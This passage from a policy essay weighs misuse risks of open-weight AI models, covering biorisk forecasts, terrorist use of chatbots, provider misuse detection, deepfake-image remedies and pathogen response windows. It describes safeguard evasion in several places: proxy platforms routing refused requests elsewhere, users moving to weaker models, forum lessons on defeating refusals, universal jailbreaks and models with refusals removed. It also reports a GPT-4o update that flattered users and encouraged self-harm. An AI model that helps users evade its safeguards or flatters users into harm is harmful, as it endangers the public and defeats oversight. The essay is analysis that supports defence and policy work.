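The same forecasters also estimated the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion in damage. The median was again 0.3%, but a quarter of them gave 0.005% or less, and another quarter gave 1% or more, which is at least 200 times as high.

When 65 of them answered again after learning the trial's result, the median fell to 0.2%. Twenty-six lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. The revision was small given that the trial had surprised most of them, but it makes sense if they thought laboratory skill was only one of several obstacles.

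Parry and colleagues also asked the forecasters about a different result. If 25% of novices with models completed the core tasks in a future trial and only 5% of those without did, the median estimate of the outbreak risk would rise to 0.7%. Policymakers could use this to convert a trial result into a risk estimate. But the conversion depends on the forecasters' judgement, and a year without an outbreak would be only weak evidence that their judgement was right.

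Their forecasts of future trials are easier to check. The median forecaster expected 7% of novices with models to succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% in 2030. A result of 25% this year would show that they had badly misjudged how quickly models improve, and would be a reason to distrust their estimate of the outbreak risk.

Forecasts about "catastrophic" AI risk often concern very different events, as the table shows. The table includes *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a broader survey by the Forecasting Research Institute from May and June 2026.

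| Source | Event | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* | Human-caused epidemic that kills over 100,000 people, per year | 0.3%, or 1.5% if models reach certain capabilities |
| Parry and colleagues | Human-caused outbreak with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage, in 2028 | 0.3% before the trial's result, 0.2% after it |
| GovAI | Epidemic caused by a lone attacker, per year | 0.15%, or 1.0% with much more capable AI |
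| Forecasting Research Institute | AI-driven event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, by the end of 2050 | 62% (experts), 70% (superforecasters) |

The high figures in the last row are for a much smaller disaster over more than 24 years. Spread evenly, they come to about 4% and 5% a year. The disaster also need not involve a weapon or an attacker.

### A post-mortem written in advance

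A pre-mortem starts by assuming that something has gone wrong and then works out how it could have happened. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (2026) does this for cyber, biological and chemical terrorism. Its authors include Stephen Casper and Max Kamachee, who also worked on the study of open video models. The paper examines which mistakes by developers, distributors and governments might contribute to an attack, and ends with two invented scenarios and nine predictions that events could prove wrong.

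The pre-mortem defines a major event as a terrorist incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Casper said in the Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* that these thresholds come from laws on frontier AI. The death threshold is 2,000 times lower than the one in the institute's 2025 forecasts. An attack could therefore confirm the pre-mortem's warning but provide little evidence about the risk of a pandemic.

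Casper predicts that a very large AI-enabled attack will probably involve either an open-weight model or a poorly safeguarded closed one, because developers have many more ways to safeguard a closed model. The prediction would fail if investigators traced the first such attack to a well-safeguarded closed model. But it covers a great many models, and it does not separate the risk of publishing weights from the risk of safeguarding a closed model badly.

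Predictions like this also can't be proved wrong until an attack happens. They are useful mainly because they commit people to an explanation in advance, which makes it harder to change the explanation afterwards to fit the facts. Casper hopes the work will help prevent an attack, or at least lead to a better-informed discussion that prevents a second or third one.

Casper sees credible risks "within months, or a year or two, if not now". He acknowledges more uncertainty about biology and chemistry than about hacking, because there is less open research and no major incident has occurred. He does cite an attack in India in which, he says, people had consulted models about toxic compounds such as ricin. This is evidence that attackers ask models for such help, but not that the answers made them more dangerous.

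### Would terrorists bother?

Some terrorism researchers doubt that generative AI will change much, because attackers have usually preferred tools that are cheap, reliable and easy to get. The Provisional IRA, for example, timed bombs with a gadget sold to remind drivers about their parking meters. Al-Qaeda invested heavily in chemical and biological weapons in the 1990s and early 2000s but never showed that it could use them in a serious operation. Terrorists were killing people with knives and vehicles while political leaders warned of weapons of mass destruction and, later, terrorist cyberattacks.

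Terrorist groups' use of AI so far fits this pattern. They have used it for propaganda, translation and similar work, mostly on a small scale and with little visible effect. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* expects AI's effect on terrorism to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". An article in Breaking Defense (2026) argues that AI companies should take conventional attacks about as seriously as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones.

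Exaggerating the danger does harm too. Security agencies have limited money and attention, and what they spend on an imagined pandemic can't go toward preventing a more likely bombing. Fear of terrorists with unconventional weapons was also part of the case for invading Iraq in 2003.

The sceptics are probably right about most terrorists, but a preference for cheap and reliable methods keeps people away from biological weapons only while those weapons are expensive and unreliable. A downloaded model is cheap and easy to get, so their argument depends on the laboratory work remaining difficult. Hong and colleagues provide evidence that the work was still difficult with the models of mid-2025, but Rodriguez and colleagues give a reason to doubt that this will last.

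Al-Qaeda's history also supports more than one conclusion, because the group failed but had been willing to spend years and a good deal of money on weapons that were neither cheap nor reliable. Carpenter and colleagues describe the writer Holden Karnofsky's worry that the people who want to make a biological weapon and the people who know how are almost separate groups. If a model gave some of the people who want such a weapon the skills to make one, past failures would be a poor guide to future attempts.

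People can accept the sceptical view of ordinary terrorism and still worry about an exceptional attack. Broekaert and Clarke aim to give a sober account of how Islamic State adopts technology, based on the group's past behaviour. They still say that counterterrorism agencies should not overlook rare, unforeseen "Black Swan" events or open-source AI models.

The sceptics' best point is about motive, which a laboratory trial can't measure. If almost nobody wants to cause a pandemic, even a large increase in skill might add little risk. One way to learn more is to interview former members of terrorist groups. Antonia Juelich, a co-author of the pre-mortem, conducted nearly 60 interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram about the use of AI, according to *Five Things* (2026). Interviews can uncover failed experiments that never led to an attack. But former members may not resemble current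 ones, and they can't speak for a lone attacker who never joined a group.

The disagreement about skill would be easier to narrow. Researchers could repeat the novice trial with more participants and a strong open-weight model from 2026 that has had its refusals removed. If people with the model did no better than people without it, the sceptics' case would be much stronger. An increase of 15 percentage points, Righetti's example of a result with consequences for policy, would make that case depend almost entirely on the hope that nobody capable of an attack wants to carry one out.

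## Would anyone notice the misuse before the damage?

If someone used a downloaded language model to plan an attack, probably nobody would notice the model's part in time, though someone might notice a suspicious purchase or hear from a worried accomplice. Abusive pictures are discovered because other people see them, but a model's answers can stay on one computer until after the attack, or forever. The most detailed evidence of worrying use so far comes from a company that could examine what its customers asked. The developer of an open-weight model can't see what people ask once they run the model themselves.

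### How abusive pictures come to light

A fake intimate picture usually surfaces after somebody shares it. The person it depicts, or a friend, sees it and reports it to the website, the police or a hotline such as the IWF's. The file alone is often enough to show an offence.

Websites can then look for copies automatically by reducing each upload to a short code, called a hash, and comparing it with a list of hashes from known abuse material. An ordinary hash changes completely if a single pixel changes, so sites also use perceptual hashes, which stay much the same when someone resizes or compresses the picture. Neither kind can match a new picture until a person or an automated classifier has recognised it, and an image model can make a new one in seconds. Tech Against Terrorism warns that the volume of AI-generated and AI-edited material could defeat hashing.

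Investigators can sometimes work out which model made a picture. Some popular programs for running image models save the prompt and the model's name in every image file, but many websites strip this information from uploads and a careful user can delete it. A seized computer is better evidence, because it may hold the base model, an add-on and the photographs used to train that add-on.

The record still misses whatever people make at home and never share. The number of pictures that analysts count is roughly

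pictures made × share circulated × share of those found

Suppose offenders make 100,000 pictures and circulate a fifth of them, and analysts find a tenth of those, or 2,000. If offenders later make 200,000 but circulate only a tenth, perhaps because people who can generate their own have less need to trade, analysts would still find 2,000 although production has doubled.

The hidden pictures still do harm, and an offender who makes them may also be a danger to children nearby. But much of the harm to the person in the picture begins when someone circulates it or threatens her with it, and in both cases someone other than the offender learns that it exists. The media record therefore probably captures a larger share of the harm than of the misuse.

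### Text that looks like research

Using a language model to help with an attack leaves much less evidence than misusing an image, video or voice model. The attacker asks questions and reads the answers. Those answers are usually legal to possess, unlike a picture of child abuse, and much of the text would look the same if a student had asked for it. The harm comes later, from a bomb, a poison or a pathogen, and the weapon doesn't show where its maker got advice.

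A provider that keeps records of conversations can see some of this earlier. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes misuse of Claude that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. It includes five cases in which scientists used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. To Anthropic's knowledge, no company had published such evidence before.

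The first case began in May 2026, when an automated classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered a mosquito-borne virus in ways that might help with vaccines or make the virus more dangerous. The virus already circulates in nature, so a deliberate release would be hard to tell from an ordinary outbreak.

The classifier had blocked every exchange about the application, but Anthropic investigated further because the work was to take place at a military research institute. It found a platform serving dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer its models. The platform disguised where its traffic came from and sent a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse.

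In the second case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about how bird flu adapts to mammals. Classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models block such work, so the researcher used only the company's weakest models, and Anthropic judged the help to be mostly clerical. In the third, a reseller's customer had a much stronger model, Opus 5, draft a whole grant application about the family of viruses that includes smallpox. This took about an hour. The last two cases involved projects on venoms and toxins, whose stated aims were mostly medical.

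The last three cases largely got past the classifiers because they fell outside what the classifiers were designed to block. Anthropic had built the classifiers to keep novices from learning how to make known weapons capable of catastrophe. The toxin researchers were experts working on new compounds that could become medicines or poisons, and Anthropic says its classifier let most of this through by design. The smallpox-family application didn't trigger a block because it was about weakening a virus. A classifier strict enough to stop all three would also block a good deal of ordinary medical work.

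These cases looked suspicious mostly because of their context. The reseller's account used a randomly generated email address, and its logins came through proxies that it shared with accounts Anthropic had already banned. One of the toxin researchers wrote quarterly progress reports with Claude and told it to keep the descriptions of the toxins vague. Someone who saw only a question about proteins would not see any of this.

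Anthropic does not claim that any of these scientists intended harm, and it withheld their names and countries. Even a complete record might not settle what they intended. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, where most of the thousands of researchers thought they were doing basic or defensive science. A researcher in such a programme could describe the work honestly to a chatbot and still be wrong about its purpose.

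The report's most quoted number is the roughly 35 research efforts Anthropic found when it searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions. Scripps News, carrying a CNN story, described these as efforts "with potentially concerning activity", but Anthropic called most of them ordinary civilian science and said some had notable potential for misuse. The number shows how much research a provider can see in a month, but it is not a count of weapons projects.

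Nobody outside Anthropic can check these accounts, and the company has a commercial interest in the idea that closed models are safer, since it sells them. But it admits some unflattering facts, including that the operator of the first platform returned within days of the bans and its users kept reaching Claude. The report can't show how many similar users Anthropic missed.

### The same work without a provider's records

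Because Anthropic was the provider, it could examine requests, connect accounts that belonged to the same people and search past activity. The bird flu researcher could have had the same kind of clerical help from a downloaded model, leaving no account to ban and no messages for a company to examine. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* also credits the discovery partly to Anthropic's oversight of the system Claude runs on.

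Other cases in the report show how much a provider can learn from seeing its users' requests. A cell in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets. It test-fired one, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude to work out why. Anthropic notes that governments, United Nations panels and other outside investigators have historically pieced such programmes together from recovered hardware and public sources, which they can do only once there is hardware to recover. In another case, a man who described himself as a procurement manager in Moscow asked for supplier lists, price quotes and tender documents. Each request looked ordinary, and only the whole series showed an attempt to get around European export controls.

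AI providers can no longer see misuse once people switch to models they run themselves. A consultant in Mali, probably working with the state intelligence service, used Claude to build a surveillance platform covering about 25 million SIM cards. The finished platform runs on local language models, so when Anthropic banned the account, it interrupted the consultant's engineering work but didn't stop the platform. Anthropic knows about the local models only because the consultant used Claude to build the system around them, and it can't see how the intelligence service now uses them.

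Closed models don't always leave a record either. Some business customers use services with "zero data retention", where nobody stores their requests or the answers. They often have good reasons, such as protecting patients or trade secrets. The platform in the first biological case used such a service to hide what its users were asking, and those users continued to reach Claude this way after the bans. But the provider of a closed model can still change its terms, or offer the model's strongest biological abilities only to customers it has checked, as Anthropic now recommends.

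Better detection on closed models may also push users towards models that nobody monitors. The bird flu researcher moved to weaker models, and the platform's developer sent sensitive requests elsewhere. Neither is known to have used a downloaded model, but an open-weight model with its refusals removed would have served the same purpose. If people with something to hide are the first to leave, a closed provider could see fewer suspicious cases each year while the total across all models rises.

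### What former Boko Haram members described

The jihadist group Boko Haram used AI for about three years before the public learned how. The Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy published the results of Antonia Juelich's interviews with former members in northeast Nigeria in July 2026, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. Juelich writes in Homeland Security News Wire's *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* that the group began using AI in 2023 and that the interviews took place in the summer of 2025 and early 2026.

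Former members of both main factions said that the group had used AI to plan attacks, improve explosives, work out how to use captured weapons and review afterwards what had gone wrong. Trainers linked to Islamic State had come from abroad to teach selected commanders, and both factions had set up special units to question the models. A former commander described one unit of 23 people working in a solar-powered building, according to Dnews' *«Απλώς ρώτα το Grok»*, a Greek report that draws on Al Jazeera. A person working alone would have been even harder to discover, because a secret shared by 23 people is more likely to get out.

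Outsiders had been watching, but mostly saw propaganda. Tech Against Terrorism had archived more than 5,000 pieces of AI-generated content from extremist spaces online. According to Modern Ghana's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror*, until the interviews people had largely inferred such groups' use of AI from their posts in forums and Telegram groups, and experts thought it was mostly for propaganda and recruitment. Propaganda, like abusive pictures, is easy to count because it is made to be seen, while advice on planning a raid is meant for a few commanders. Anyone who judged the group's use of AI by what it published would have missed most of what its former members later described.

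The interviews are evidence of late discovery, but not of anything special about downloaded models, because the members named mainstream services: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. Some of these companies may have had records of the conversations. Members said they moved to new accounts when they lost old ones, so some companies may also have banned accounts without announcing it. A provider's records allow early discovery only if someone reviews them, recognises the user and tells others.

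The accounts are also limited evidence. ADF Magazine reports that the interviewees were last involved with the groups in 2024, but HSToday's account includes training sessions that continued until 2025, so some of the later details may be second-hand. Juelich did not measure how much AI had improved the group's abilities, and she does not claim that it enabled attacks that would otherwise have been impossible. Graig Klein, a terrorism researcher at Leiden University, told Modern Ghana that her findings fitted his research. He expects AI to make existing methods more effective and thinks new kinds of attack are less likely.

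Juelich had worked on Boko Haram for almost a decade before people would talk to her about this. Interviews like hers can't serve as an early warning, because they depend on members leaving the group, surviving and trusting an interviewer.

### What the incident tracker can attribute

Tech Against Terrorism tracks public cases in which AI served as an operational assistant in terrorism, violent extremism or mass violence. By July 2026 it had recorded more than 30 cases, involving at least 11 AI tools and linked to more than 70 deaths.

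The word "linked" covers a wide range of contributions. One case is the car bomb that killed at least a dozen people near Delhi's Red Fort in November 2025, about a sixth of the deaths in the tracker. The National's *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (2026) quotes the finding that the plot's "in-house engineer" had used ChatGPT and YouTube for research. That supports the claim that an attacker used a chatbot, but it doesn't show how many people would have died if he had used only YouTube. The tracker's death toll is not an estimate of deaths caused by AI.

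GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, lists three other cases from 2025 in which it considers AI's specific impact hard to determine: an explosion in Las Vegas, a school stabbing in the Finnish town of Pirkkala and an explosive device thrown onto subway tracks in New York. In the New York case, the suspect claimed to have used AI. If he had said nothing and used a model on his own computer, investigators would have had to find the evidence on that computer.

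Cases also enter such records late. Hadley, in *Guardrails Under Test*, calls arrests and prosecutions that cite an AI model a lagging indicator, because they reflect conduct from months or years earlier and include only cases that led to charges. Entries in public registers also depend on when cases are published. OECD's *AI Chatbots Used by Terrorist Groups to Plan Attacks and Manufacture Weapons*, an entry in a monitor of AI incidents, is dated 13 July 2026, days after the Boko Haram study appeared, although Boko Haram had been using AI for years by then. The entry, which has an AI-generated summary, states that the chatbots' help directly facilitated terrorism and resulted in deaths. Juelich's claims about Boko Haram are more cautious. A later reader who counted register entries by date would mistake a surge of reporting in the summer of 2026 for a surge in terrorist use of AI.

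The public record on altered open-weight models is almost empty. Tech Against Terrorism's October report identified one extremist chatbot and found no other evidence that terrorists or extremist groups were using the models it discussed, according to CBS News. Enter.co's *IA y terrorismo* says a neo-Nazi trained the chatbot from a modified open model and sold access to it. He had to tell people about the chatbot to find customers, but a group using the same model for its own planning would have no reason to reveal it.

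How reassuring this record is depends on the chance of finding out. Suppose that 20 groups were using altered models to plan attacks, and that each had a 50% chance of being discovered within a year. The chance that all 20 would stay hidden is

0.5²⁰ ≈ 0.000001

so an empty record would be almost conclusive evidence against so many groups. If each had only a 2% chance of being discovered, it is

0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67

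and an empty record would be the most likely result. Nobody has measured the true chance. But the record may also be empty because few terrorists have bothered with downloaded models. Boko Haram's former members said they could get round the refusals of ordinary chatbots, which would have left them little reason to run a model of their own.

### Purchases, hosting logs and seized devices

People who plan an attack leave traces outside their conversations with a model. Police and intelligence agencies stopped plots long before chatbots existed, without help from chemistry textbook publishers. On this view, a downloaded model only returns investigators to their position in 2021, and the records that Anthropic searched are useful but society managed without them. The table compares the main traces.

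| Trace | When someone could first notice it | If the model runs on the attacker's own computer |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's record of conversations | During planning | Does not exist |
| Accomplices, informants and online forums | During planning | Remains, but the attacker may need fewer people |
| Purchases and laboratory orders | During preparation | Remains |
| Files on a seized device | After a search or an arrest | Remains unless deleted or encrypted |
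| Physical evidence from an attack | After the damage | Remains, but is unlikely to show a model's part |

The objection is right about several of these traces, but it assumes that using a model leaves the rest of the plot unchanged. In the cases Anthropic described, people often used Claude in place of colleagues. The Yemeni cell had it do the work of software engineers, and one subscriber in Mali used it as the main engineering workforce for a national surveillance system. When a plot needs fewer people, there are fewer who could talk, make a mistake or turn out to be an informant.

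A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that each person who knows about a plot has an independent 10% chance of exposing it. A plot with ten people then comes to light with probability

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

and a plot with two people with probability

1 − 0.9² = 19%

The 10% figure is invented, and a model can't replace everyone, since it can't drive a car or stand guard. But attackers who get advice from a private model may avoid some of the contact with other people that would once have gotten them caught.

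Online forums are a similar source. Dnews reports that Tech Against Terrorism's researchers got into a technical forum for Islamic State supporters and found participants teaching one another how to get past chatbots' safeguards. Someone who needs such lessons has to look for them where an investigator may be watching. Someone with an abliterated model doesn't need them, but may still have to ask for help finding or running the model.

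Purchases are the most promising of the remaining traces, because an attacker needs materials and equipment as well as instructions, and suppliers can check what customers order and who they are. Many companies that make DNA to order already check both. These checks work equally well whether the attacker's advice came from Claude, a downloaded model or a library. They work less well when the buyer has an ordinary reason to buy. The people in Anthropic's biological cases were working scientists, some at institutions with access to dangerous viruses, so their orders would probably have looked normal, while a lone novice's would stand out more.

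Hosting logs help reveal misuse only if the attacker needs a hosting company and that company keeps logs. An attacker is most likely to need one for the largest models, such as Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. An attacker who rents hardware directly, or settles for a smaller model that runs at home, usually leaves no conversations for a host to examine.

Seized devices can contain the fullest record of what a model contributed. Programs for running models at home often save past conversations, so a laptop may hold the whole exchange. But police need a reason to seize it. If other evidence leads them to a suspect before an attack, the laptop can help convict him and identify others involved. Otherwise, they find the conversation too late to stop the attack, though it can still help prevent later ones.

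Early records also prevent harm only if someone acts on them. Digital Public Square's *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?* describes a violent attack that the perpetrator had allegedly used ChatGPT to plan. OpenAI did not contact the local police about him, although its safety team had recommended action. The choice is not always easy, because a company that reported every alarming conversation would overwhelm the police with false alarms and expose many innocent people to investigation. With a downloaded model, no company has a record of the conversation, so no company can decide whether to warn anyone.

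## Can the harm be repaired once the weights are public?

Nobody can recall an image or language model once its weights are public. But people who call open-weight models irreversible may mean the release, the injury, or the time lost before anyone responds, and the last two differ a great deal between image and language models. A website can take down a fake picture and spare the victim some further harm, but nobody can undo an infection. Delay also does more damage when the harm spreads by itself. If the response comes four weeks late, a fake picture stays online for four more weeks, while an outbreak that doubles every week becomes 16 times as large.

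### The withdrawal of Stable Diffusion 1.5

In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group, reported that the LAION image collection contained links to child sexual abuse material. LAION immediately took the collection offline. Eight months later it released a cleaned version with more than 2,000 links deleted, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. But cleaning the collection does not change models already trained on it. David Thiel, who wrote the Stanford report, said the next step was to withdraw the "tainted models".

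The Stanford group had identified one of these, Stable Diffusion 1.5, as the most popular model for generating explicit imagery. On 29 August 2024, Runway deleted the model's official page on Hugging Face. Runway described this as the planned retirement of research models it no longer maintained, though a Berkeley researcher had asked the company days earlier why the model was still public. Researchers who had pressed for the removal called it a "major triumph" in IEEE Spectrum.

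By 7 September, nine days later, the same model was back on the same site under another account. Hugging Face still listed this copy in November 2025 with a count of 2.36 million, presumably downloads over the previous month. Automatic downloads inflate such counts, but the model was clearly still in heavy use. Another copy was online in August 2026, and Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card* described it as a mirror of the withdrawn original.

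Hugging Face could have deleted these copies too, so they are weaker evidence than they seem that withdrawal is futile. It could not have deleted the copies on people's own computers. But if every website had dropped the model, many casual users would probably have given up, as they probably did when Civitai removed its models of real people.

Casper and colleagues make a similar distinction. A developer that stops offering a model can make it much harder to get, they write, but has no reliable way to keep people from using and sharing the copies they have. They give the example of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which had over 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face. People have also published hundreds of versions of gpt-oss without its refusals, according to Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*

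### What the owner of a hosted model can change

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model offered through ChatGPT. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version without users having to install anything. If OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models had shown the same fault, the company could have published a corrected version, but each user would have had to choose to download it.

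The same control lets a company respond when someone finds a way around its safeguards. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes weaknesses in two closed models, Grok 4.5 from xAI and Gemini 3.1 Pro from Google. Researchers at Far.ai, a nonprofit, discovered hundreds of "universal jailbreaks" in them, which are prompts that defeat a model's safeguards on many subjects. Both companies can patch their models if they choose to.

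xAI was slow to decide when people began using Grok to undress photographs of real women and children. Interest exploded on 31 December 2025, after Elon Musk shared a picture of himself in a bikini that Grok had made. Grok generated more than 4.4 million images in the nine days to 8 January, about 14 times as many as in the nine days before, according to a press article in a record of the U.S. House of Representatives (2026).

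The first restriction came on 8 or 9 January. Musk's social network X, where Grok answers requests in public, limited image generation and editing to paying subscribers. Lawmakers and victims called this "insulting" and "not effective" (Nolan, 2026, *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation*). TechSpot noted that people who didn't pay could still make the same images in the separate Grok app.

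On 14 January X announced it had stopped the Grok account from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing, even for subscribers. Kapoor (2026) reports in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* that X also blocked users from generating images of real people in underwear or bikinis, but only where such images are illegal. TechSpot mentioned reports that people could easily get around the editing restriction. The British regulator Ofcom (2026) welcomed the change but continued the investigation it had opened two days earlier.

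The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok had by then produced about 3 million sexualised images, including 23,000 that appeared to show children. According to The Decoder, the group analysed a sample of 20,000 images out of 4.6 million and found 101 that appeared to show children. Because that count is so small, the true number of such images could be between about 19,000 and 28,000 from sampling error alone. The group also used AI to help sort the images, which may have added errors.

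About 29% of the sexualised images of children in the sample were still accessible on X on 15 January, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. Even after X removed a post, anyone with the image's direct URL could still open it. The restrictions reduced Grok's later output, but the existing images needed a separate remedy.

### What the remedies for images repair

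The main American remedy is the Take It Down Act of 2025, which makes it a crime to knowingly publish, or threaten to publish, intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated images. *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* (Cole, 2026) describes James Strahler, the first person convicted under it. He had threatened and harassed women in Ohio with real and AI-generated sexual images, and had posted more than 700 images to a website dedicated to child sexual abuse. He kept harassing his victims after police first charged and released him. In September 2026 a court sentenced him to 15 years in prison.

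The sentence keeps Strahler away from his victims and may deter other people, but it doesn't retrieve the pictures. Criminal law also can't cover every file. As Cole reports, a federal appeals panel ruled in August 2026 that the Constitution protects possessing AI-generated abuse material at home if it depicts no real child. The defendant still faces charges of producing and distributing such material.

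Since 19 May 2026, the Act has required online platforms to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim, along with any identical copies they know of. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2026) enforces this duty and reminded 15 large companies of it shortly before the deadline. The day after the deadline, the FTC sent warnings to 12 companies that offer "nudify" tools. Each violation can cost a platform $53,088, according to the University of Michigan's *Legal pressure key to removing nonconsensual nudity online*.

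Four months into enforcement, the FTC was still asking victims to report platforms that had ignored their takedown requests (*How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images*, 2026). It does not appear to have brought a case against a platform yet, so there is little evidence on how well the takedown duty works.

Earlier tests give some reason to expect that a legal duty will help. According to Indicator, X failed to remove deepfake nudes that researchers reported to it in 2024. The University of Michigan study found that X took down AI-generated nudes far faster when the report alleged copyright infringement than when it cited X's own rules on nudity. American law already gave X a strong reason to act on copyright complaints, and the new Act gives it a similar reason to act on complaints from the people in the pictures.

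The 48 hours begin with the request, so the victim has to find the picture first. She then has to find the right form, which can be hard because, as Indicator reports, advertisements for paid services sometimes push it down the search results. The duty also covers only identical copies, not the new pictures that someone can keep making of her. Techdirt's *Hey Platforms* warns that victims may be unable to keep up, and describes their fear that anyone who looks them up online, including employers and new partners, will find the images. That fear can continue after every copy is gone, because victims have no way of knowing that none remain.

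Asking for removal can make the harm worse. RadarOnline's *FBI Moves to Seize 'Nude Leaks' Sites* (2026) describes an FBI affidavit about a website accused of selling stolen intimate images. Victims who wanted their pictures removed had to send the site a photograph and identification. Investigators allege that the site later sold a collection that appeared to include removed pictures, together with copies of the victims' identification documents.

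Governments sometimes take whole websites offline instead. Dutch authorities shut down a pornography site that Strahler had used, and the US Justice Department seized several sites in June 2026, according to TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026). Taking a site offline removes many pictures at once, but not the copies that visitors saved.

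Pressure from payment companies can get models removed as well as pictures, as it did when Civitai banned models of real people. But Civitai gave uploaders a short notice period, and users organised an archiving effort on the chat service Discord, as 404 Media reported. Deleting the files before announcing the ban would have left less time to copy them.

Payment pressure also works poorly on a business that can find another way to get paid. The site in the FBI affidavit stopped taking payments through Coinbase, yet an administrator later claimed that it earned $25,000 to $30,000 a month. The FBI was still able to identify at least 163 customers in the United States from the site's old payment records.

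Some legislators have tried to ban the tools that make the pictures. xAI sued in July 2026 to block Minnesota's ban on "nudification" technology. Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, condemns the apps but thinks the company is probably right that the law is unconstitutional. Even if a ban survived in court, it could do little about a model that people already run at home.

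### Counterparts for a pathogen

Most of these remedies have a rough counterpart for a pathogen, but the counterparts repair less or have to work earlier.

| Remedy for images | Nearest counterpart for a pathogen | What the counterpart can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Prison for the offender | Existing laws against murder and biological weapons | Bring back the dead, or deter someone who expects to die |
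| Removal of a picture and its copies | Isolation, treatment and vaccination | Undo illness and death that have already occurred |
| Hosting rules for models of real people | Hosting rules for models without refusals | Stop a group that already has a copy |
| Payment pressure on websites | Checks by suppliers of DNA and equipment | Help after the attacker has the materials |

This contrast has exceptions. Public health agencies do contain outbreaks, and some harm from images is permanent, since victims of sexual blackmail have killed themselves. But the two cases differ in how much harm is left to prevent when the response begins. A platform can delete a picture by itself within hours of a complaint, and each deletion leaves the victim with one less copy to worry about. Containing an outbreak may require millions of people to change their behavior, and infections keep growing while people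 persuade one another to do so.

Knowledge that someone has already used can't be removed. If a model explains to an attacker why an experiment failed, deleting the model and the conversation won't make him forget the explanation. Taking down copies of the model may keep the next person from learning it, but stopping this attacker requires blocking something he still needs, such as a material or a piece of equipment. For the worst harms, then, most of the useful work has to happen before an attack, and preferably before the model is public.

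### The adaptation window

Once a closed model has a dangerous ability, people can foresee that models available to anyone will have it too, and they can build defences in the meantime. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, calls this interval an "adaptation buffer" (also known as an adaptation window). In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), she proposed that governments plan around it.

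Toner was responding to a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to keep dangerous models from spreading by tracking advanced chips, securing model weights and strengthening safeguards. She accepts that terrorists might use AI to cause a catastrophe but doubts that anyone can restrict access indefinitely. A model needs a fixed level of ability to help with a particular weapon, and the cost of reproducing that level falls quickly after the first model reaches it.

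She compares this to an imaginary world in which a nuclear bomb needs less uranium every year. Inspectors could at first watch a few large facilities, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Restrictions would become both more intrusive and less effective. She therefore favours short delays, used urgently to prepare. For biology, her examples of preparation include screening DNA orders, stockpiling protective equipment, expanding disease monitoring and developing vaccines that work against many strains.

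The open image model Stable Diffusion came out only about four months after the closed DALL-E 2. In 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open models trail the best closed ones by the same amount. The match is partly a coincidence, because one figure compares two products and the other measures general ability across many models. But the gap in biology may be similar. According to The Next Web, the nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, was only a few months behind leading closed models on biological and hacking tasks and refused none of the biology tasks that could serve harmful ends.

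Whether four months is long enough depends on the defence. An attacker also needs time to prepare, which helps defenders, but defenders lose whatever time it takes them to recognise the danger. A defence is ready before the attack if

time to build it ≤ lag of open models + attacker's preparation − time to recognise the danger

Suppose the attacker needs six months and researchers need three months to establish what the closed model can do. Defenders then have 4 + 6 − 3 = 7 months. If researchers need six months instead, defenders have four. The novice laboratory trial took six months just to go from its last session to publication.

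A company could set up a removal form and start matching copies of reported pictures in either period. X took two weeks to change Grok once the pressure was strong enough. Legislators were much slower, and the American removal duty took effect 45 months after Stable Diffusion's release. A late removal rule is still worth having, because it applies to pictures already online as well as to new ones.

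Vaccines take longer to develop, and delays do more harm. In 2020, in an emergency and with enormous public funding, drug companies took about 11 months to get from the coronavirus's published genome to the first Western authorisations. They also knew which virus they were fighting. Defenders preparing for an attack would not, so they would have to work on vaccines that protect against whole families of viruses, or on factories that can switch quickly to a new product. Either is likely to take years. Stockpiling masks is faster and doesn't depend on guessing the pathogen, so some of Toner's measures might fit into a short window even though vaccines would not.

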